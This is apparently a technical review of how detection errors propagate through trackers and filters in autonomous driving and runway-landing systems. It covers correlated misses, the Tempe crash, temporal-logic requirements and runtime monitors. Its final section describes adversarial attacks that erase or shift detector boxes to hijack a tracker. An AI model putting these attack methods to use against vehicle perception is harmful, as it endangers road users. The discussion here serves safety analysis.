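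The confirmation and persistence times also depend on the frame rate. If an engineer kept H = 6 and R = 60 but ran the detector at ten frames per second, confirmation would take 0.6 seconds, or 8.3 metres of travel at 50 km/h, and a lost object would persist for six seconds.

### An 83% detection rate without a track

Some trackers require the H detections to be consecutive. The tracker in *Dual Matching Attention Networks*, for example, drops a new track if the detector misses the object in any of its first frames. If the detector repeatedly finds a pedestrian in five frames and misses them in the sixth, its detection rate is 83%, but with H = 6 the tracker never confirms a track for that pedestrian.

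Once a track is confirmed, a much lower detection rate can be enough to maintain it. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes a tracking procedure in which each match resets the count of missed frames to zero. With R = 60, a repeating pattern of one detection followed by 59 misses can keep a track alive indefinitely, at a detection rate of only 1.7%. Each new detection must still overlap the prediction, which becomes unlikely if the object changes speed. The average detection rate is therefore not enough to establish whether an object has a track.

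An M-of-N rule is less sensitive to single misses. It confirms a track when the detector has found the object in at least M of the last N frames. Under a six-of-eight rule, the tracker confirms the track of the pedestrian in the example in the seventh frame, when it has six detections and one miss.

The drawback is a greater risk of false tracks. The table compares the two rules over eight frames, assuming that errors in different frames are independent. In the last row, the false detections all appear in the same place.

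| Chance of confirming a track within eight frames | Six in a row | Six of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Real object, detected in 90% of frames | 64% | 96% |
| False object, detected in 10% of frames | 3 in a million | 23 in a million |

For an object that the detector often misses, the wait under the strict rule can become very long. If the detector misses an object with probability p in each frame, independently, the average number of frames before H consecutive detections is

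((1 − p)⁻ᴴ − 1) / p

For H = 6 and a miss rate of 10%, this gives 8.8 frames, or 0.29 seconds at 30 frames per second. At a miss rate of 50%, it gives 126 frames, or 4.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 58 metres. If the detector finds a pedestrian in dark clothing in only half of the frames on average, the car could therefore reach them before the tracker creates a track.

### The same miss rate with independent and correlated errors

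The formula for the average wait assumes that misses are independent, which also makes long gaps look almost impossible. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, the probability that it misses them in ten given consecutive frames is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion.

Now suppose that each miss is followed by another with a probability of 0.9. The average miss rate stays at 10% if a detection is followed by a miss with a probability of about 0.011. The probability of ten consecutive misses starting at a given frame is then 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9%, which is almost 400 million times as high as with independent misses.

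| At 30 frames per second | Independent misses | Correlated misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Average length of a gap | 1.1 frames | 10 frames |
| Ten misses from a given frame on | 1 in 10 billion | 3.9% |
| Average time between gaps of at least ten frames | about 12 years | about 9 seconds |
| Track confirmed after the first six frames | 53% | 85% |
| Still no track after two seconds | about 5 in a million | at least 340 in a million |

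The last two rows use H = 6 with consecutive detections. Correlation makes fast confirmation more likely, because good frames cluster just as bad ones do. But if the pedestrian first appears during a bad period, the delay can be long. An average would combine the few dangerously long delays with the many short ones.

A larger R helps, but less than it would if misses were independent. With R = 60, the correlated detector would still lose a continuously visible pedestrian about once every 28 minutes, while a detector with independent misses would practically never lose one. A larger R also makes the tracker keep false obstacles for longer, so an engineer can't simply increase it until the risk of losing a pedestrian is negligible.

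### When is filtering justified?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, examined what a filter requires from a neural network. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, treat the network as a sensor that measures something with an error. They list the assumptions that filtering methods make about these errors:

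- Their mean is zero, so the network makes no systematic error.
- Their covariance is known, meaning the size of each output's errors and how the errors of different outputs vary together.
- They are uncorrelated from one time step to the next.
- They are uncorrelated with the filter's initial state and with the unpredictable part of the object's motion.

The Kalman filter doesn't require normally distributed errors. If the errors aren't normal, it may no longer be the best of all possible filters, but it is still the best linear one.

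A filter can't remove a systematic error by averaging. If the detector always places a pedestrian 6 pixels too far right, the track will settle 6 pixels too far right, however many frames the filter uses. Tests of the network usually show that its average error is within a limit, but not that the errors cancel out. Cima and colleagues recommend correcting the training data first. If that fails, engineers should identify the conditions in which the systematic error occurs, deal with them separately and test statistically whether the mean error is zero elsewhere.

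Correlation over time has a similar effect and also makes the filter overconfident. If each detection has a standard deviation of 4 pixels, the average of ten independent detections of a stationary object has a standard deviation of 1.3 pixels. When all ten have the same error, the average is no better than one detection, but a filter that assumes independence still calculates 1.3 pixels. It then gives too little weight to new detections that could correct the track.

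Whether errors in neighbouring frames are correlated depends on their cause. Cima and colleagues distinguish two cases:

At an **isolated discontinuity**, the network makes a large error on one particular image, but changing a single pixel might be enough to restore a good result. The next frame differs in many pixels, so another large error is no more likely than usual, and a tracker handles such errors well.

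Some large errors occur in **weak regions**, which are conditions where the network had little training data or the task is harder. The next frame comes from the same conditions (a runway in fog, for example, will still be in fog a tenth of a second later), so another large error is more likely than usual.

If a network performs poorly in some operating conditions because training data was scarce, more data can fix that, but it can't restore detail that fog has removed from the image. Cima and colleagues therefore want engineers to check average errors separately for different parts of the operating conditions. The overall average may be good even if the network fails for many frames in a row in one part.

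This distinction also affects the value of proofs about single images. Local robustness rules out large errors very close to a chosen image, including many isolated discontinuities. Outside deliberate attacks, a tracker absorbs those errors better than any others. But a weak region can contain images around which the detector is stable and always wrong.

Cima and colleagues also applied these ideas to a system that detects other aircraft, but EASA and Daedalean removed the tracking analysis from the public version for confidentiality. Daedalean's work with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is more open.

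### A test of the filter for runway landings

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera system that guides a small aircraft to a runway. A detector finds the runway, and a tracker follows its bounding box. Four copies of a second network, trained from different starting points, then estimate six geometric properties of the runway in the image, such as the angles of its edges. Conventional software converts these properties into the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway, and a Kalman filter smooths the result.

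Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long the second network's errors stay correlated, using the integrated autocorrelation time. This estimates how far apart in time two measurements must be to count as uncorrelated. For the five properties they list, the average over the approaches in the training data was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds. On one approach to a runway outside the training data, the time ranged from 0.6 to 6 seconds.

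At the system's six frames per second, three seconds is 18 frames, which together then contain about as much information for averaging as one independent measurement. A two-second (12-frame) average would hardly reduce these errors, whereas it would reduce the standard deviation of independent errors by a factor of about 3.5.

The filter tests nevertheless assumed independent errors. Balduzzi and colleagues simulated a straight approach and a curved one, both starting three kilometres from the runway. In each time step they calculated the true runway properties, added a random error and converted the result into a pose. They repeated this 20 times per approach and compared three versions:

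| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No filter | Small errors in the runway properties caused large errors in the pose, especially on the curved approach |
| Two-second moving average | Less noise, but some outliers in glide slope, altitude and distance on the curved approach |
| Kalman filter | Much less noise and no large outliers on either approach |

These simulations show that the filter works when errors are independent, as it assumes, but they can't show how well it handles the correlation in the measured errors. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this and, for a complete analysis, recommend looking for the source of the correlation, including it in the simulations or using a filter designed for correlated errors. They also call for a very large number of simulated approaches instead of two.

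The condition of zero mean has a similar problem. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of the error statistics because the network's errors there were clearly biased and would have shifted the estimated glide slope. They suspect that a lack of training data caused the bias, which would make this runway an example of a weak region. Removing it made the simulation fit the filter's assumptions better, but the network's errors would still be biased when an aircraft landed there.

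Even without that runway, the errors didn't average to exactly zero. For the horizontal position of the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet, the mean error was 0.28 times the network's predicted standard deviation. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated ranges for the true means, assuming for illustration that a million test images had given the same averages. For four of the six properties, the range didn't include zero. The biases are small compared with the random errors in a single frame, but they become more important as the filter averages the random errors away.

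### How often would the tracker lose the runway?

Balduzzi and colleagues calculated probabilities for the runway tracker instead of running simulations. The tracker uses a Kalman filter for each box and corrects for camera movement, which it estimates from the image. Its locking and unlocking thresholds correspond to H and R.

If the detector misses the runway in 10% of frames and the unlocking threshold is five frames, the calculated chance of losing the track at least once in five minutes is 1.6%. A threshold of ten frames reduces this to 1.6 in 10 million. With a miss rate of 5% and a locking threshold of five, the tracker takes an average of 5.84 frames, or just under a second, to confirm the runway.

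All of these figures assume that frames are independent, which Balduzzi and colleagues describe as a simplification. In the earlier example of a correlated detector, 90% of misses are followed by another. At six frames per second and with a threshold of ten frames, that detector would lose the track about seven times in five minutes, whereas it would almost never do so if frames were independent.

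The example is plausible. Its misses have an integrated autocorrelation time of 17 frames, or 2.8 seconds at six frames per second, which is within the range that Balduzzi and colleagues measured. However, their measurement concerns the network that estimates the runway's geometry, and the detector's misses may be either more correlated or less. Without data on those misses, the figure of 1.6 in 10 million is best read as an illustration of the method.

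The analysis of false tracks also assumes independence. False detections that appear at random places form a track only if they fall close together several times in a row. Let f be the probability of a false detection in a frame, A the share of the image in which the boxes must fall, and H the locking threshold. The probability of a false track is then at most (A · f)ᴴ, which is 1 in 10¹⁵ for f = 0.1, A = 0.01 and H = 5.

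But a stretch of road that looks like a runway produces a false detection at the same place in frame after frame. The tracker then confirms the error, and requiring a few more detections only delays the confirmation. Balduzzi and colleagues report that all the false detections in their test flights were of this systematic kind. They attribute them to a lack of data and a detector setting that favoured false detections over misses. The formula therefore does not cover the false detections that occurred in the flights, which have to be prevented in the detector itself or caught by some other check.

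The study also describes the locking rule in two ways. Its description of the tracker requires "at least" a certain number of detections, while its probability calculation requires them to be consecutive. With a threshold of five, a detector that repeatedly makes four detections and then one miss would satisfy the first rule but never the second. A requirement for a tracker should therefore state which rule applies and what happens to the count after a miss.

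### Calibrated uncertainty for each runway corner

Newer work on landing has concentrated on the condition that the filter is given the size of the errors. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway and predict a standard deviation for each coordinate. A Kalman filter can use these predictions directly. In the pedestrian example, a detection with a standard deviation of 4 pixels moved the estimate from 304 to 306.2. If a network predicted 12 pixels for a blurred image, the gain would fall from 0.36 to 0.06 and the estimate would move only to 304.4.

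This works only if the predictions are calibrated, which means that errors of a given size occur as often as predicted. Valentin and colleagues tested calibration on images from LARD, the runway dataset that several of the formal proofs also used. Their networks located the corners with mean errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. They examined one network further and found that its predicted uncertainties were nearly calibrated but slightly too small. They suggest increasing the standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use.

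A network can be calibrated on average over a whole dataset and still make errors that are correlated over time. For example, its errors could keep the same sign throughout each approach but balance out across approaches. The filter would then have the right variance for each frame but would become overconfident as it combined the frames.

Valentin and colleagues also adapted a consistency check from satellite navigation. The real positions of the runway's corners are known, so the system can calculate the aircraft pose that best fits the four detected corners. It then projects the real corners into the image from that pose and compares them with the detected ones. The four corners provide eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for checking consistency. If the differences are large compared with the predicted uncertainties, the system rejects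 the result.

In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. Valentin and colleagues simulated the same error on all their validation images, and the check clearly separated the faulty results from the normal ones. But their printed pseudocode rejects a result when the probability density of the disagreement is high, which would discard good fits and accept bad ones. An engineer should implement the rule described in the paper's text, which is correct.

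The check could keep some persistent errors out of a filter, because it doesn't need errors in different frames to be independent. If a network misplaced the far end of the runway in a hundred consecutive frames, it could fail the check in every one. But Valentin and colleagues tested the check on single images, without a filter, and they point out that it becomes weaker when the corner errors are correlated. If all four corners shift together in a way that fits another possible pose, the check won't detect the error, and if the shift lasts, the filter's estimate will shift too.

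## How consistent are detections from one frame to the next?

A tracker can bridge a missing detection because it stores where an object was and how it moved. This history helps only if the system matches each new detection to the same object. If the class changes or the box jumps, the system may lose the history even though the detector finds something in every frame.

### The changing class in the Tempe crash

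On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

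The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Every class in the table after the first came from LiDAR.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
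| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted a path from the object's earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It assumed, for example, that a vehicle in a lane would follow the lane. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it had no record of the woman's movement across the road. Objects of class "other" had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. Even when she kept the same class a little longer, the goal for that class led the software to predict that she would be in the next lane.

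The lost time left the car too little room to stop. By the NTSB's figures, the car was about 46 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash. It needed about 42 metres to stop within the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained.

A count of missed objects would not have revealed this problem, because the system detected the woman throughout. A constant class might not have saved her either. If the system had always classified her as a vehicle, it would still have assigned her the goal of following the lane. The NTSB notes that the design did not consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The crash also provides little evidence of how often camera detectors change an object's class, because the recorded changes came from radar and LiDAR.

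Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber had made extensive changes by then, so this does not show how much keeping the history would have helped on its own.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was instead the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

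The braking design also increased the risk. To avoid reacting to false alarms, Uber's system suppressed braking for one second after recognising an emergency. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because it could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits. Volvo's own emergency braking system was off while Uber's system drove. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

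### Why a proof for one frame does not cover the next

Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the wall behind it has a brightness of 200. If the pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel, pixels along the edge of the coat change by 160. A proof with ε = 1/255 covers changes of at most 1 per pixel, so it doesn't cover the next frame, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

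The car's own movement has a similar effect. At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, a car gets 1.4 metres closer with each frame. A pedestrian 40 metres away whose box is 100 pixels tall will be almost 104 pixels tall in the next frame, so edges all over the body shift. If the light also changes and the camera's automatic exposure brightens the image by 5%, a pixel value of 200 rises to 210. IoUCert's proofs cover much larger brightness changes, but only if nothing in the image moves.

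Single-frame proofs can be combined for a recorded drive. If a verifier proves that a detector will find a pedestrian in each of 60 recorded frames despite any noise of up to ε, then no noise within that limit can make the detector miss the pedestrian in any of them. But the proofs do not apply to the different frames that the next drive will produce.

Boxes can also be correct in every frame and still be inconsistent. Suppose a pedestrian is standing still, the true box is 40 pixels wide, and the required IoU is 0.5. The detector could place its box 13 pixels too far left in one frame and 13 pixels too far right in the next. Each box has an IoU of 0.51 with the true box, so both pass, but their IoU with each other is only 0.21. A tracker that requires an IoU of 0.3 for a match would treat the second box as a new object. If the required IoU with the true box were 0.7, the two boxes here would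 have an IoU of at least 0.48 with each other.

A robustness property for sequences would therefore have to cover the images that the camera could record a moment later, given how fast the car and the pedestrian can move and how the light can change. Because a few numbers can describe these changes, the bounds could be tighter than for pixel noise. However, the verifier would need a model of how the image depends on those numbers, including the background revealed when an object moves. The property would also have to compare outputs between frames. It could require that the class stay the same, that the box move no further than the object plausibly could, and that no gap in detections last longer than the tracker can bridge.

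### How much do results change between similar frames?

Two studies from 2019 used videos to measure how consistent a model's outputs are from one frame to the next. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues) tested a dozen types of image classifier and found that more accurate models were also more stable. None of the training techniques tested reduced instability consistently across the models.

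In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) used a stricter test and included detectors. They picked one frame from each video and compared it with up to ten frames before and ten after, about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Four expert reviewers checked 71,660 pairs of frames and rejected 19% because the label was wrong or the two images looked too different. This left 3,139 chosen frames, with a median of 20 similar neighbours each.

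A classifier passes this test on a chosen frame only if it classifies every similar neighbour correctly. Shankar and colleagues point out that this would be the same as local robustness if the neighbours were all the images within a distance ε. Here the neighbours are about 20 real images, so a computer can test them all. For detectors, the researchers replaced each chosen frame with the neighbour that gave the lowest average precision (AP). The last column of the table shows the drop in AP when only the position of the box counts, not its class.

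| Detector | AP on chosen frames | AP on worst neighbours | Drop | Drop for position only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 79.4 | 63.7 | 15.7 | 10.6 |

Ignoring the class reduced the drop only partly, so the detectors also had trouble placing the boxes consistently.

These drops reflect frames that a classifier got right but that had at least one neighbour it got wrong, which is different from the per-frame error rate. The best classifier's accuracy on the same videos fell from 84.8% to 70.2%, so about 17% of the frames it got right had such a neighbour. If errors in the 20 neighbours were independent, an error rate of just under 1% per frame would produce this result. Shankar and colleagues report that the best models in the study by Gu and colleagues lost only about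 3%, and attribute the difference mainly to that study's less strict measure.

The study also offers some evidence on whether resistance to small pixel changes carries over to neighbouring frames. A classifier trained against such changes lost 13.5 points of accuracy, falling from 54.3% to 40.8%, while a standard one lost 15.0 points from a much higher starting accuracy of 67.5%. (The main results table prints the first drop as 12.4, but the two accuracies it lists differ by 13.5.) Shankar and colleagues call the gain modest, and training with added noise did not help. None of these models had certified robustness, so a certified model might do better, but the result gives little reason to expect that protection against pixel noise will stabilise a detector on video.

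All three detectors are older than the YOLO models that researchers now verify, and the videos came from general collections rather than vehicle cameras. The numbers are therefore a poor estimate of how often a current detector in a car would change its output.

### Measures that depend on the order of frames

Average precision does not depend on the order of a video's frames, so it cannot measure consistency from one frame to the next. Measures that do depend on the order can rank detectors differently. The table shows four measures for the earlier example of two detectors that each miss a pedestrian in 10 of 100 frames. Here the first detector misses the pedestrian in every tenth frame, and the second misses the pedestrian in ten consecutive frames in the middle of the video.

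| Measure | Every tenth frame missed | Ten in a row missed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames with a detection | 90% | 90% |
| Changes between detected and missed | 20 | 2 |
| Longest gap | 1 frame | 10 frames |
| Frames with no miss within ten frames on either side | 0% | 70% |

The worst-neighbour test in the last row gives the first detector the lowest possible score, although a tracker can bridge its short gaps more easily. A count of changes is just as misleading here. The longest gap is the most useful of these measures for a tracker that deletes tracks after a fixed number of misses.

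For the system in Tempe, the number of class changes would have mattered more, because each one discarded the object's history. Identity switches, which tracking benchmarks count, depend on the tracker as well as the detector. An engineer can also measure how far a box jumps by calculating its overlap with the object's box in the previous frame. These measures don't replace average precision, because a detector that misses every object in every frame would still count as perfectly consistent.

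### Writing consistency as a formula

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites the Tempe crash as a reason to state such requirements formally. In one of its examples, the system must assign every new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears.

Temporal logic can express requirements with operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). The versions engineers use for control systems work with a fixed set of signals, such as speed and steering angle. But the number of objects in a camera image changes from frame to frame, and the requirement compares one object at two times.

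Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) solves both problems. It can refer to every object in a frame, and it can store the time at which the formula selected an object so that a later part of the formula can refer back to it. In slightly simplified notation, the part of the requirement about keeping a class is:

□ ∀a@x: class(a) > 0 ⇒ □ ∀b: (b = a and b is later than x) ⇒ class(b) = class(a)

The formula applies to every object a at every time x. If a has a class, every later detection b with the same identity must have the same class. If a has no class yet (class 0), there must be a moment within one second from which the object always has a class.

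The second part is stricter than the sentence it translates, because it requires the object to exist and have a class in every remaining frame of the recording. An object that starts without a class, receives one in time and then leaves the image would violate the formula, although the sentence allows it to disappear. Requiring a class only in the frames where the object is present would avoid this.

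Neither version requires the class to be correct. A system that always classifies a pedestrian as a vehicle satisfies the requirement, which is therefore useful only alongside a test of accuracy. However, engineers can check it on unlabelled recordings because the check does not use the true classes.

In Tempe, the requirement would have failed 3.8 seconds before impact at the latest, when the class began to alternate. That was 2.6 seconds before the system recognised an emergency. However, this assumes that the woman kept one identity. If a system gives an object a new identity whenever its class changes, the formula is applied to a series of short-lived objects, none of which changes class.

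Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that the tracker assigns identities correctly, but they also suggest a substitute, which is to match objects whose boxes overlap and whose classes agree. To check the requirement that an object keeps its class, an engineer would have to drop the class condition, because it would exclude every object whose class changed.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which, unlike TQTL, can describe how two boxes overlap because it adds operations on regions, such as intersection and area. For example, it can be used to require that a car's box share at least 10% of its area with the same car's first box during the following three frames. They also used STPL to check the labels in the KITTI driving dataset, with a rule that a confidently detected object that is not near the image borders may disappear only if another object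 hides it. They found inconsistent occlusion labels in 17 of 21 recordings.

### A cyclist who becomes a pedestrian

Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran the detector SqueezeDet on six KITTI frames, which cover 0.2 seconds at the assumed 25 frames per second. The object with identity 2 violates the class requirement, as its classes in the six frames are cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, pedestrian and cyclist.

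The box coordinates suggest two different problems. Between the second and third frames, the class changes but the box moves only slightly (IoU 0.76), so the detector did change its classification. In the fifth frame, identity 2 belongs to a much narrower box, which closely matches one that had identity 3 in the fourth frame. This second change is probably an error in the identities, because the researchers assigned them by hand and acknowledge that some are wrong.

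In several frames, the detector placed a wide "cyclist" box and a narrow "pedestrian" box on the same person. NMS keeps both because their classes differ. Some of the apparent changes may therefore depend on which of the two boxes passed the score threshold.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest that if the requirement is too strict, it could be relaxed to the right class in only four out of five frames. They give this version in words, but an engineer could write it as a formula by listing the five ways to choose four frames out of five. The cyclist's detections would still fail, because the class is right in only three of the first five frames and three of the last five.

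At 25 frames per second, the weaker requirement allows five wrong classes every second. Whether that is safe depends on the next stage. A tracker that ignores brief changes could handle these errors, but the software in Tempe would have discarded the object's history each time the class changed.

### The cost of checking

Checking an arbitrary STPL formula against a recording is PSPACE-hard, which means that no efficient general method is likely to exist. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore restrict how a formula may refer back to earlier times. The class requirement meets this restriction because it stores only one time. If a frame contains up to S objects, the formula uses k object variables together and the recording has n frames, the checking time grows at most in proportion to

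Sᵏ · n²

for a formula of fixed length without operations on regions. Such operations add further cost.

The measured times roughly follow this pattern. For a requirement that an object keep exactly the same box, doubling the recording from 100 to 200 frames increased the checking time from 16 to 64 seconds on a laptop processor. At 25 frames per second, 200 frames are eight seconds of video, so the check took eight times as long as the recording. For the occlusion rule, which uses three object variables, doubling the number of objects from 20 to 40 increased the time from 2.4 to 20 seconds. Much simpler rules took milliseconds. These times are acceptable for searching recordings after a drive, but the slower checks take too long to provide warnings while the car is moving.

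### Monitoring while the car drives

Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a monitor that checks a formula as each frame arrives and stores only as many frames as the formula needs. Its logic, much like STPL, extends TQTL with operations on regions. They connected the monitor to a driving simulator, a YOLO detector and a tracker, and simulated a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly stepping out and a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road.

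They monitored two rules:

- **Consistent detection:** an object with a score above 0.8 that is not near the edge of the image must also have been present in the previous frame, with a score above 0.7.
- **Smooth movement:** an object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30% of its area.

Each check took about 0.007 milliseconds with two objects in view and 0.5 to 0.6 milliseconds with ten, a small part of the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second. But going from five objects to ten multiplied the time by at least 27, so a crowded crossing would need its own test. Balakrishnan and colleagues don't report how many violations the monitor found, so it is unclear how useful the warnings would be.

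The first rule can also miss a lost object, because it starts from the objects detected in the current frame. If the detector loses a pedestrian for ten frames, the rule is violated only when the pedestrian is detected again, and never if that doesn't happen. The reverse rule, that every confident detection in the previous frame must have a successor in the current one, would catch the loss immediately. The original rule would also raise a false alarm when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car and the detector correctly finds them at once.

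The printed formula for the second rule contains a logical error. It requires some object in the previous frame such that, *if* it has the same identity, the boxes overlap enough. Any object with a different identity satisfies this condition automatically, so a box can jump across the image without violating the formula whenever the previous frame contains a second object. Replacing "if" with "and" would fix the error. The program may implement the intended rule, but the error shows why formulas need testing too. Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe STPL formulas as complex even for experts and call for tools to debug them.

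Even with correct formulas, a monitor checks only the sequence it is run on. A thousand hours without a violation do not prove that the next hour will have none, although they can support a statistical estimate if the conditions stay the same.

### Proofs for networks that take several frames

Some networks take a whole video clip as input, which lets a verifier cover several frames in one proof. Most work on verifying these networks concerns video classifiers, which assign one label, such as "hammer throw", to a clip.

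*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019), by Wu and Kwiatkowska, covers networks that extract features from each frame and then process them in order with a recurrent part. The method changes the optical flow, which describes how far and in what direction each part of the image moves between frames, instead of changing pixels independently. The aim is to find the maximum safe radius, the largest distance within which no change to the flow alters the label.

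The method assumes a known limit on how fast the network's output changes with its input, so checking a finite grid of flows is enough, because the output cannot change much between neighbouring points. One search looks for small changes that alter the label, and each gives an upper bound on the safe radius. A second search gradually raises a lower bound, which is still a valid guarantee if the computation stops early. *When to Trust AI* (2023) includes the method in its overview of certification and illustrates it with a hammer-throw video.

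Flow is closer to real movement than pixel noise is, but the guarantee covers only the label of one clip, not where an object is or whether a tracker would keep the object's identity.

The more recent *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* reports the first robustness validation of large video classifiers against geometric changes, such as rotating or scaling the image, over long sequences. The method relies partly on heuristics. It gave no incorrect results on a large set of benchmark problems, which is good evidence that it is sound but not a proof. These geometric changes transform the whole image together, whereas in driving, a nearby pedestrian grows faster in the image than the buildings behind as the car approaches.

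Researchers still debate which changes to allow. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, object that the usual pixel limits assume an attacker who can add noise to every frame of a video. They also describe existing verifiers as either too conservative or too computationally demanding. Ordinary testing is not standardized either. According to *VCR-Bench* (2026), results for video classifiers depend on choices such as clip length and which frames the network receives, and the field has no equivalent of the standard benchmarks for image classifiers.

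A detector in a car usually processes each frame separately, so these proofs do not apply to it directly. A verifier could treat several frames as one problem by using a copy of the detector for each frame and comparing the copies' outputs. For the small YOLOv3 model in IoUCert's tests, six frames would mean 1,440 candidate boxes instead of 240. The verifier would also need a description of how the scene can move between frames, or it would have to allow for sequences that no camera could record.

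## Do single-frame failures predict failures of the whole system?

Researchers have mainly used deliberate attacks to measure how single-frame failures affect the whole vehicle, and such attacks can cause far more failures than ordinary driving. Three studies compare an attack's effect on the detector with its effect on later stages of the system. They are not fully independent, because Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine, worked on all three.

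### Erasing a box and shifting it

With a reserved age of R = 60 frames, an attacker has to make the detector miss the object 60 times in a row to delete its track. Jia and colleagues translate this into a success rate of at least 98.3%, or 59 frames out of 60. If frames are independent, even that is too low for a reliable attack. At 98%, the probability of 60 misses in a row from a given frame on is 0.98⁶⁰, or 30%. A 95% chance would require a rate of just over 99.9%.

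A longer attack allows more than one chance for 60 consecutive misses. With a miss rate of 98% per frame, the first such run would be complete after 118 frames on average, or about four seconds at 30 frames per second. At 72%, the rate in a road test that Jia and colleagues cite, it would take more than a year on average. Clustered misses would shorten the wait, possibly by a great deal.

Shifting a box takes much less effort, because the tracker matches the false box to the track and uses it to update the velocity, which is then wrong too. Suppose a stationary pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and the tracker requires an IoU of 0.3 for a match. A false box 21 pixels to the right of the predicted box has an IoU of 0.31 with it, so it matches. Suppose the filter then moves the track by 36% of the distance between the two boxes and adds 25% of that distance to the track's velocity in pixels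 per frame. In the next frame, the attacker places another false box 21 pixels to the right of the new prediction.

| | After one false box | After two false boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Error in position | 7.6 pixels | 20.4 pixels |
| Error in velocity | 5.3 pixels per frame | 10.5 pixels per frame |
| Error in the next prediction | 12.8 pixels | 30.9 pixels |
| IoU of that prediction with the real box | 0.51 | 0.13 |

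If the attack stops after one frame, the real box still matches the track and corrects it. If the attack lasts two frames, the real box no longer matches, so the old track continues in the wrong direction for up to R frames, and the pedestrian has no correct track until the detector has found them in H new frames.

Jia and colleagues tested this with YOLOv3 on 20 dashboard videos, hand-picked from 100 random clips. In half the clips they shifted a parked car into the road, and in the other half they shifted the car ahead out of it. The attack needed two to three frames on average and almost always worked with three. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave new detections. Erasing the box for fewer than R frames worked in at most about 25% of cases. In those cases, the camera car changed direction during the gap, so the prediction no longer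 fitted the object.

An attack counted as successful in these percentages if the real object's box matched no existing track when the attack ended. The test had no planner or brakes, so it didn't measure crashes. The false car could stay in the road for two seconds, long enough to cause needless braking. The car ahead would lack a correct track for only 0.2 seconds, unless the attacker went on to erase its box. Jia and colleagues also edited the video files instead of placing anything on a real car. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, a 2026 study of cars that share sensor data, shifted boxes caused needless braking and a collision in a simulation with a tracker and a controller.

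A guaranteed IoU of 0.5 with the pedestrian would rule out both false boxes in the example. But the existing proofs do not cover this attack, which can change the pixels in a small patch of the image by any amount.

### Why the simulated car still stopped

Wang and colleagues studied how detection errors affect a car's braking. They printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away. For each of nine distance ranges, they measured how often the detector found the sign. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly discarded correct detections to match the measured rates. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and standard controllers.

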